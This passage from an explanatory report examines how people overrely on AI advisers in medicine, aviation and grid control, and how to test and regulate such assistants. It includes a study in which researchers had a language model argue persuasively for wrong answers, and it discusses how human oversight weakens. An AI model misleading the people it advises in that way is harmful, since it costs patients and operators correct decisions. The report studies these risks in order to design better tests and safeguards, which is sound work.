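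It's easy to see why this standard is so hard to meet. Let A be the share of cases where only the AI is right, and B the share where only the person is. Let a be the proportion of the A cases in which the person takes the AI's advice, and s the proportion of the B cases in which they stick to their own answer. If they keep the answer whenever both are right, the pair beats the AI alone only if

B × s > A × (1 − a).

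In the CORA study, A was 23.2% and B was 6.5%. The physicians kept 65% of the right answers that CORA contradicted. At that rate, they would have had to accept at least 82% of its correct advice to beat CORA, but they accepted 64%. Even physicians who never gave up a right answer would have had to accept 72%.

The physicians therefore followed some wrong advice, but they lost more by ignoring right advice. Medical Economics calls the second tendency algorithm aversion, a habit of overriding a computer's advice even after learning that the computer is more accurate. About three-quarters of the studies on the topic found it, and it was strongest in highly trained experts such as physicians. The experts who are best at resisting bad advice may also be rejecting a lot of good advice.

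A better AI makes B smaller, because it leaves fewer cases in which only the person is right. That makes it even harder for the pair to beat the AI. A hospital could reasonably ask whether the physician's check is still worth doing on questions like these. But multiple-choice questions cover only a narrow part of medicine, and CORA answered only the questions for which it had found enough material, which were fewer than half of the original set.

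### Do better models make the problem go away?

All these language models have had more capable successors, and a model that is rarely wrong will rarely mislead anyone. Chanda and colleagues ran CORA with several models on the same 2,207 questions. CORA was wrong on 14.5% of them with Gemma 3, the weakest model, and on 7.0% with GPT-5. If error rates keep falling like this, it may seem pointless to worry about how people respond to the remaining errors.

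The objection is strong. In the study with physicians, CORA was wrong and the physician right in 6.5% of decisions, and the physician gave way in 35% of those, or 2.3% of all decisions. If a better model cut the 6.5% to 2%, physicians would lose fewer right answers than before even if they followed every piece of wrong advice. A good enough model would therefore do less harm per decision than its predecessor, however much people overrelied on it.

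But people are more likely to miss the errors that remain. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss puzzles about physics, probability and logic with a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. Each person had five conversations, and the model was right in all, half or none of the first four, depending on the person.

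When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they adjusted well to the model's record. They followed it 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. But trust also made them easier to mislead. In the first experiment, some students faced a model that argued for a false answer in the fifth conversation. Their confidence shifted towards that answer by about 46 points if the model had been right every time before, and by about 23 points if it had been right half the time.

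That comparison involved 45 undergraduates, and each student's last question was the one they had felt least sure of, so the effect on a professional working in her own field could be much smaller. The direction of the effect is still what one would expect, because people who sensibly rely more on a more accurate system are also easier to mislead when it fails.

When people didn't see the correct answers, they didn't adjust at all. A model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and a model that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. Reliance also started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. Many professionals work in conditions closer to these, without the correct answers at hand. A dermatologist may not learn whether a diagnosis was right until weeks later, or may never learn if the patient goes elsewhere.

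People also become worse at finding errors as errors become rarer. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) had people sort items into targets and non-targets. They missed a larger share of the targets when there were fewer of them, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In one experiment where a tenth of the items were targets, individuals missed more than half of them. Combining several people's judgements reduced misses in most conditions, but not in that one. If each of three people independently misses 60% of the targets, a majority vote among them misses about 65%.

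Those people weren't checking an AI, and an AI's errors may be easier or harder to notice than the targets they were looking for. But a person supervising an AI that is wrong once in a hundred cases is looking for a much rarer target than if it were wrong once in ten. Bainbridge made a similar point about operators who watch a display on which very little happens.

Employers could pay the people who supervise AI to stay alert, but *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed rises as the AI becomes more accurate. The paper adds that accuracy has to be considered together with volume. In its example, AI triples the number of applications that reach a review agency, while better screening halves the agency's error rate. As a result, the agency approves 50% more harmful applications.

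Average accuracy can also improve greatly while some kinds of cases stay difficult. Chanda and colleagues wrote open-ended questions from case reports published after the models' training ended. CORA with GPT-5 got 80.5% of these right, compared with 93.0% of the multiple-choice questions. The two formats aren't directly comparable, and journals tend to publish unusual cases, but those are also the cases where a physician is most likely to want help.

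So better models should reduce the harm per decision, perhaps by a lot. We still need to know what people do when the AI fails, especially in work where one failure could kill someone. In such work, the person is there mainly to catch the rare failure, and their ability to catch it seems to weaken.

### Does unaided skill decline?

When the AI is wrong, a person can still get the case right only if they remember how to handle it without the AI. Bainbridge expected that ability to weaken when people don't use it.

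The evidence from medicine is still limited. Medical Economics reports a loss of skill among endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, after they worked with AI during colonoscopies. It also reports that other physicians may become less proficient as they rely on AI for diagnosis or for writing records. Evidence from one specialty can't show how common the loss is, and the skill of spotting small growths in a moving picture may fade faster than knowledge of which diseases cause a rash.

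Most of the trials described here took place in a single sitting, so they can't show the effects of long-term use. The CORA study lasted 20 to 30 minutes. It measured how physicians who had learned dermatology mostly without AI responded to AI advice, and physicians who train with AI from the start may respond differently.

Even a moderate loss of skill would matter when the AI is wrong. Working alone, physicians in the CORA study correctly answered 52% of the questions that CORA got wrong, and they kept about two-thirds of those right answers when they used it. If years of use lowered their unaided accuracy on these questions to 42% and nothing else changed, their accuracy with CORA would fall from 34% to 27%. It would probably fall further, because people who know less seem to be more easily swayed by wrong advice.

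To measure the loss properly, researchers would have to test how well people work without AI before they start using it and again months or years later, and compare them with colleagues who never used it. Researchers who only compared results before and after could mistake a change in the patients for a change in the doctors. Such studies will get harder to run as more people start using AI.

A loss of skill would also distort every later trial that uses an unaided baseline. Suppose physicians score 75% alone and 85% with an AI, and five years later they score 70% alone and still 85% with it. In a new trial, the AI's measured benefit would be 15 points instead of 10 only because the physicians had become worse at working without it, and patients would be no better off.

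## How should AI assistants for high-stakes control work be designed and tested?

Before an airline or a power company installs an AI assistant, it should test how well people do when the assistant is wrong and how well similar people do without it. In a recent study of airline pilots, six in eight diverted to an airport that was about to fill up when an aid recommended it, compared with one in eight of those who received no recommendations.

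### What is in use and what is on trial

On 21 September 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began limited use of a planning tool called SMART at the three main airports around Washington, D.C. According to MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*, SMART combines 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict where traffic will build up. It then recommends changes to flights before they leave. FAA staff review every recommendation, and managers at local facilities can accept or decline it.

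FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* explains that SMART is meant to cut delays rather than improve safety, and that it plans hours, days or even weeks ahead. Its reviewers therefore have much more time than a pilot in flight. Neither article reports how well the reviewers recognise a poor recommendation.

The controllers' union said it had taken no part in designing, testing or introducing the tool, according to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). The FAA may still have consulted individual staff. The National Academies' *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) recommended that users take an active part in developing such tools, that developers test them in simulations with people, and that the tools be introduced gradually. The FAA is following at least the recommendation to introduce them gradually.

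Controllers who guide individual aircraft use tools that predict flight paths and point out possible conflicts but don't suggest what to do, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026).

AI advice is also new to power grid control rooms. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions as one of the first such tools in use there. When parts of the grid are likely to become overloaded, it offers the operator several plans for relieving them, and the operator decides what to do. TenneT, the Dutch grid company, developed it for planning a day ahead, which gives the operator hours to compare the plans.

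*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes an assistant that uses language models to run the simulation programs engineers use to study a grid. Picault and Goubet hope it will explore more solutions than anyone could by hand, and help newcomers whom busy experts have little time to teach. Both uses could make poor advice harder to catch, because an engineer can't easily repeat such a large search by hand, and a newcomer may not recognize a poor answer.

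Nuclear plants seem to be keeping this kind of AI further from the controls. In 2024, PG&E announced a generative AI tool for searching documents at Diablo Canyon, the nuclear plant it runs in California.

### Pilots choosing where to divert

A diversion is a landing at an airport other than the planned destination, for example because of a technical fault or a sick passenger. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested an aid for choosing that airport with 32 professional pilots from four German airlines. Each pilot flew a simulator with a tablet beside it. The tablet showed a map and a table of the surrounding airports, with their runways and weather, the time to reach them and the fuel left on arrival.

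Eight pilots had only the map and table. For another eight, the aid also recommended up to three airports once an emergency began. It scored airports on criteria such as fuel, using a weighted formula that the researchers had tuned by hand. This made it closer to the old optimisation tools than to a learned model. A third group got no recommendations but saw coloured hints about possible problems at each airport, such as a wet runway, even before anything went wrong. The fourth group had the hints in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

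Every pilot faced the same three situations in the same order. The table compares the first two groups.

| Situation | Aid's first choice | Time pressure | Chose it without AI | Chose it with recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine fails after leaving Geneva | Paris Charles de Gaulle | Moderate | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Passenger has a heart attack between Tenerife and the mainland | Casablanca | Extreme | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
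| Hamburg closes about an hour before landing | Hanover | None | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The third situation was the misleading case. Hanover is the usual alternative to Hamburg, but every other flight bound for Hamburg also needed somewhere to land. In the real incident behind the scenario, Hanover had run out of room. The aid had no traffic data. Four of the eight pilots who had only hints chose Hanover without considering the traffic, as did three of the eight who had both hints and recommendations.

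The comparison of six pilots with one is stronger evidence of overreliance than the San Antonio flight. Fisher's test gives about a 4% probability of a split this uneven in either direction. The researchers, who had predicted the direction, reported 2%. Neither figure would remain significant after correcting for the comparison of three versions of the aid with the unaided group.

The recommendation may have stopped pilots thinking about traffic, but this is less certain. Five of the eight unaided pilots mentioned traffic, compared with two of the eight who had recommendations, and a gap of that size could easily be chance. The other two unaided pilots who avoided Hanover preferred Berlin because it was closer.

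Neither having plenty of time nor knowing the aid's limits protected the pilots. The researchers had told everyone that the AI considered nothing outside the table. SMART's reviewers also have time to think, but the FAA should not assume that time alone will protect them.

The hints also caused a problem. The aid marked slightly wet runways at Berlin and some other airports in red, and many pilots who saw the red found it hard to ignore. Pilots without hints dismissed the wet runways with a brief comment or didn't mention them. One pilot who saw the hints said, "To me, red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good." He had looked at Hanover because of the red, even though he thought Berlin's runway was fine.

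The medical emergency shows why tests should include a group working without the assistant. Four pilots who helped refine the scenarios had said they would avoid Casablanca and go to Faro in Portugal or back to Tenerife, so the researchers expected the recommendation of Casablanca to make pilots uncomfortable. Thirty-one of the 32 aided pilots chose it. That alone would have looked like severe overreliance, but seven of the eight unaided pilots chose it too. Casablanca was about ten minutes closer, and the passenger was in danger.

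The aid also saved time. After the engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided about 85 seconds sooner than unaided pilots, and those with both hints and recommendations decided about 119 seconds sooner. In the medical emergency, the group with both was 82 seconds faster than the group with recommendations alone, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Many pilots in the combined group had already settled on Casablanca in case something urgent happened, and took the recommendation as confirmation.

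*Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), which discusses this experiment, says that the continuous hints led to less overreliance than recommendations. The counts were lower with hints, but by Fisher's test, if there were no real effect, a difference at least as large as four against six would occur about 61% of the time, and one at least as large as three against six about 31% of the time. The time hints saved and the pilots' opinions are stronger evidence for them. Every pilot accepted the hints, but eleven rejected the recommendations or found them unhelpful.

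### An examination for machine controllers

Carvell and colleagues tested two AI programs with the examination that trainee controllers take at NATS, the company that manages most of Britain's air traffic. Each program controlled aircraft in a simulator through three 30-minute exercises that its developers had not seen. Instructors graded each run, and a certified assessor then decided whether the program was satisfactory in each skill.

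One program, Hawk, followed rules drawn from interviews with experts. The other, Falcon, searched for the most efficient set of flight paths. In January 2025, Falcon passed only coordination (handing aircraft on at the agreed height), and Hawk passed nothing. After its developers revised it, Hawk passed everything except safety in August. The second examination probably used the same three exercises, so some of that improvement may have come from fixing the particular faults the examiners had described.

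Falcon in January and Hawk in August both failed on safety, although neither let two aircraft get too close. They failed because trainees have to *ensure* separation, which means giving instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if the controller never speaks to the pilots again. The assessor found six cases in which Hawk had not done this, and a slow pilot or an unexpected wind could have brought aircraft too close together.

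The eastern route to San Antonio had a similar weakness, because it was safe only if the forecast was right. Both programs would have scored perfectly on a test that counted near-collisions, but instructors who looked at how the programs worked found the fault in each within three half-hour exercises.

The instructors agreed fairly well with each other. At least seven of them independently graded each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by programs, and agreement between their rankings was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They agreed about as well when grading programs as when grading people.

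The examination tested the programs alone, so it can't show how well a controller would perform with Hawk's advice. It could easily be adapted by having some trainees take it unaided and others with suggestions from Hawk, including suggestions of the kind that failed on safety. The instructors could grade both groups without knowing which trainees had Hawk's help.

### Choosing what the assistant does

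Thirty of the 32 pilots in the diversion study said the aid was most useful for its quick overview of information they normally have to collect from several places. The unaided group had that overview too. A designer might therefore get much of the benefit by improving the information and omitting the recommendation, at least in work where misleading cases are dangerous. Pilots would lose some speed without the recommendation. The designer would also have to decide which information to leave out of the table, because six pilots found the full version overwhelming.

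If the assistant does recommend a plan, it can favour one that stays safe when its predictions are wrong. A route planner could test each route against many possible forecasts instead of one, and a controller's assistant could reject any instruction that needs a second instruction to keep it safe. These plans will often be slower or use more fuel, so the assistant will look worse in tests of ordinary cases, and a buyer who compares products only on efficiency will tend to choose a less safe one.

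A separate program can check an AI assistant's advice. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) reports that designers of AI for power systems increasingly connect it to a solver, a program that calculates how electricity would flow through the grid. If a language model proposes a switching plan that would overload a line, the solver can detect this before the operator sees the plan. This helps because the solver doesn't make the same mistakes as the language model. But the solver can check a plan only against what is in the grid model. If a maintenance crew has taken a line out of service and nobody has updated the grid model, a plan that depends on that line could still pass the check.

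Adding a safeguard can also weaken existing ones. *Alternative Architectures for Distributed Cooperative Problem-Solving in the National Airspace System* (Smith, Billings and colleagues, 1999) considers a flight crew and controller who changed a flight's route without weather information that the airline's dispatcher had. One remedy was to give crews more of that information. But crews who had it might call the dispatcher less often, and the flight would lose a second person's judgement.

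Another remedy was software that alerts the dispatcher to any significant change in a flight. Dispatchers might then stop watching for changes themselves, and would get no alert in a situation the designers had not anticipated. Smith and colleagues were especially concerned about cases where a crew's inaction is the danger, since there may be no change to trigger the alert. They suggested combining several safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses.

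Designers also need to watch how people use any control they have over the advice. Some pilots in the diversion study relaxed the aid's criteria until it recommended the airport they already favoured, then took the recommendation as confirmation. Being able to edit the criteria kept them involved, but a recommendation they had engineered was little evidence that they were right.

### When does an aid pay?

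Testers can restate the earlier trade-off between automation's gains and losses in terms they can measure experimentally. Let b be the probability that a person succeeds without the aid. Let g be the probability that they succeed with the aid when its advice is right, and h the probability when its advice is wrong. Let f be the share of cases in which the advice is wrong, and k the seriousness of an error in those cases relative to an error in the others.

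When the aid is right, it raises the chance of success by g − b. When it is wrong, it lowers it by b − h, and each resulting error costs k times as much. The aid therefore helps if

(1 − f)(g − b) > f × k(b − h),

which is the same as

f/(1 − f) < (g − b)/(k(b − h)).

Suppose b is 0.80, g is 0.95 and h is 0.50 (invented values). If all errors are equally serious, the right-hand side is 0.5, so the aid is worth using as long as it is wrong in fewer than 33% of cases. That limit falls to about 4.8% if errors in the misleading cases are ten times as serious, and to about 0.5% if they are a hundred times as serious.

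The simplest version of the model uses the same b for both kinds of case, which can be badly wrong. In the CORA study, physicians working alone were right about 71% of the time overall, but only 52% of the time on questions that the AI got wrong. Using 71% for both kinds suggests that CORA stopped being worthwhile once a physician's error on a question CORA got wrong was about three and a half times as harmful as one on a question it got right. The real figure was about six times, because CORA led to 104 more right answers where it was right and 17 fewer where it was wrong. An average b can also make the harm look too small, as it would for the patients who were easy for nurses alone but on whom the nurses' algorithm did poorly.

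The model also treats h as fixed. People tend to follow a system more as it becomes more accurate, so h may fall as f falls. If h in the invented example dropped from 0.50 to 0.30, the limit at k = 10 would fall from 4.8% to about 2.9%. A developer who improves the AI therefore has to measure h again.

An aid can save time without improving decisions. In the diversion study, recommendations hardly changed which airport pilots chose after the engine failure, so g − b was close to zero, but they saved pilots 85 seconds. To weigh that saving against errors, an airline has to put both on one scale. If a poor diversion wastes an hour, and a wrong recommendation leads five more pilots in eight to make one, the expected loss from each wrong recommendation is about 37 minutes. If every second counts equally, the aid saves time overall only when it is wrong in fewer than 3.6% of cases. But a minute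 spent deciding with one engine could matter far more than a minute's delay on the ground, and pilots and accountants may disagree about how much more.

Another calculation shows why designers must account for how well people perform without AI. In *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, Tajima (2026) used a simulation to estimate how accurate an AI must be to keep a nurse's error rate below a target. For a beginner doing a complex task with a target of 10%, the AI had to be at least 89% accurate. The simulation's measure of reliance on AI is based partly on experiments in which members of the public predicted the results of speed dates, so hospitals shouldn't use the estimate as a standard, as Tajima warns.

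His main model also assumes that nurses are always right when they ignore the AI. If that were true, an AI could never help them. He therefore tried a second model, in which the error rate is

R(1 − A) + (1 − R)(1 − p),

where R is the probability that the nurse follows the AI, A is the AI's accuracy and p is the nurse's own. Subtracting the nurse's unaided error rate, 1 − p, leaves R(p − A). In this model, the AI helps whenever it is more accurate than the nurse, however much the nurse relies on it.

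That result depends on nurses following right and wrong advice equally often. In the invented example above, an aid that is right only 70% of the time still helps people who are right 80% of the time alone, because they reject enough of its bad advice. To find out whether this applies to its own staff, an organisation has to measure g and h with people using the aid, because it can't work this out from the separate accuracies of the AI and the staff.

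### How to test for it

Testers first have to decide what to compare the aid with. Pilots diverting a flight today collect their information from several sources, so the study's unaided group, which had all of it in one table, was probably better off than a real crew. Comparing the aid with this group was a good test of what the recommendations added, but not of whether an airline should buy the whole system. Adding a third group with today's tools would test that too.

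The test then needs misleading cases. Developers can supply some because they know which simplifications they made. Others can come from records of the AI's past mistakes. People who do the job can think of situations that both sources miss. Before the diversion study, the four pilots who reviewed the scenarios brought up the traffic at Hanover unprompted.

Philip Smith later worked on making this a regular part of testing. He lists a 2014 paper with Rinehart and colleagues on using scenarios defined by subject-matter experts to explore the safety of autonomous aviation systems, and a 2016 paper that applied a structured version of the method to a control station for several drones. But experts can be wrong about what their colleagues will do, as the Casablanca case showed. The unaided group's answers provide a check. If most people in that group also choose the answer the experts consider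 wrong, the case is a poor test of overreliance.

Small changes to each scenario stop people recognising it from a colleague's description. *AIRHILT* (2025), an open simulator for testing AI assistants with pilots and controllers, has six families of conflicts between aircraft. Researchers can vary the visibility, radio noise, positions and traffic in each.

Some of the misleading cases should come from faults in the systems around the AI rather than in its reasoning. Smith and Baumann's 2019 report for the FAA, *Human-Automation Teaming*, covers the unintended effects of automation during degraded operations in the agency's modernised air traffic system, and ways to mitigate them. Operations are degraded when part of the system has failed or is working badly but traffic still has to move. Their 2020 conference paper covers automation's unintended effects on users' performance more generally.

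On the day SMART started work, a construction crew in New Jersey cut a fibre-optic line, and the FAA had to pause flights across the Northeast, FedScoop reports. A tool that depends on 200 streams of data will sooner or later lose one of them. If it keeps making recommendations from hour-old weather data, staff may not notice, because the recommendations will look the same as usual. A tester can freeze one stream halfway through an exercise and record how long people take to notice and what they approve in the meantime.

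Edwards and Lee argue in *Towards Designing Graceful Degradation into Trajectory Based Operations* that designers have to know what can degrade a system before they can make it fail gently. The National Academies named software bugs, poor design and ageing hardware as causes, and advised people to keep practising any skill they would need to recover from a failure. A test of degraded operations should therefore include people whose manual skills may have declined.

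The number of misleading cases also affects the result. If half the advice in an experiment is bad, people will notice and become more careful than they would be at work. It is more realistic to give each person a run of good advice followed by one misleading case, and to vary which case that is, but this design needs many more people. A tester would need about 45 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a drop in success from 80% to 50%, whereas the diversion study had eight people.

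Even a run of good advice in one session is short compared with months of use. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) gives recommendations for experiments on people who repeatedly see an algorithm's advice. An airline could run a similar test by adding a misleading case to the simulator sessions its pilots already attend every few months.

Testers should report the results separately for each kind of case. An overall average depends on the share of misleading cases in the test, which usually has nothing to do with their share at work. With separate figures for b, g and h, anyone can put in their own values for f and k.

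An organisation has to estimate f from ordinary operation, because the experiment deliberately includes too many misleading cases. This takes a lot of data when errors are serious. If the organisation checks n typical cases and finds no bad advice, it can be 95% confident only that f is below roughly 3/n. It would need about 60 such cases to show that f is under the 4.8% limit in the earlier example, and about 600 for the 0.5% limit. Someone also has to work out the right answer for every case, and the situations that matter most may not occur during the trial.

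### What regulators require

The EU's AI Act is unusual in mentioning automation bias by name. Article 14 requires providers to design and deliver high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, override it and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. The Act covers AI used as a safety component in electricity supply, which would include some assistants for grid operators, though perhaps not one that only plans for congestion.

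These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as electricity supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 14 calls for awareness of automation bias but doesn't require anyone to test whether awareness helps. The pilots who went to Hanover knew that the aid ignored anything outside its table, and the physicians in the Pakistani trial had taken a course on judging AI critically. Article 15 requires providers to state how accurate the AI is on its own. Neither article requires them to measure how people perform when the AI is wrong, or to compare those people with others who don't have it.

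The Act mostly leaves aircraft to aviation law. In 2024, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published guidance for AI that assists people or works with them. EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which a system should work, monitor whether it is still within them, and consider how people will use it. In November 2025, the agency began turning this guidance into formal specifications. The guidance could lead a developer to compare how people perform with and without the system in misleading cases, but it doesn't require that comparison for approval.

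In the United States, rules for large aircraft require cockpit equipment to behave predictably and allow the crew to intervene. As far as practicable, the equipment must also help the crew manage the errors they can be expected to make with it, which could include accepting bad advice. But the rules apply to installed equipment, and the diversion aid ran on a tablet, which airlines usually introduce under separate procedures.

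In *The Need to Update Design and Certification Performance Standards for Operator Intervention*, Sherry and Bashatah (2025) argue that certification standards have not kept up with operators whose main job is now to step in when automation requires it. They discuss ways to measure how quickly operators respond. A limit on response time would be useful for automation that hands back control, but every pilot who went to Hanover would have responded within the limit.

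Nuclear regulation offers the closest existing model for testing these assistants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance for reviewing control rooms, NUREG-0711, calls for trained crews to work through realistic scenarios in a simulator before a new design is approved. The scenarios include failures of instruments and displays, and the plant can judge the results against an existing control room. A reviewer could ask for the same exercise with an AI assistant that gives plausible but wrong advice. However, the guidance dates from 2012 and was written with failed equipment in mind. Bad advice is often harder for a crew to detect than a blank display because it looks like any other advice.

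None of these rules clearly requires a test of how well people and the AI perform together when the AI is wrong, compared with a group working without it. An airline or grid company can still demand such a test from its supplier, and is in a good position to do so because it employs the people who would take part.
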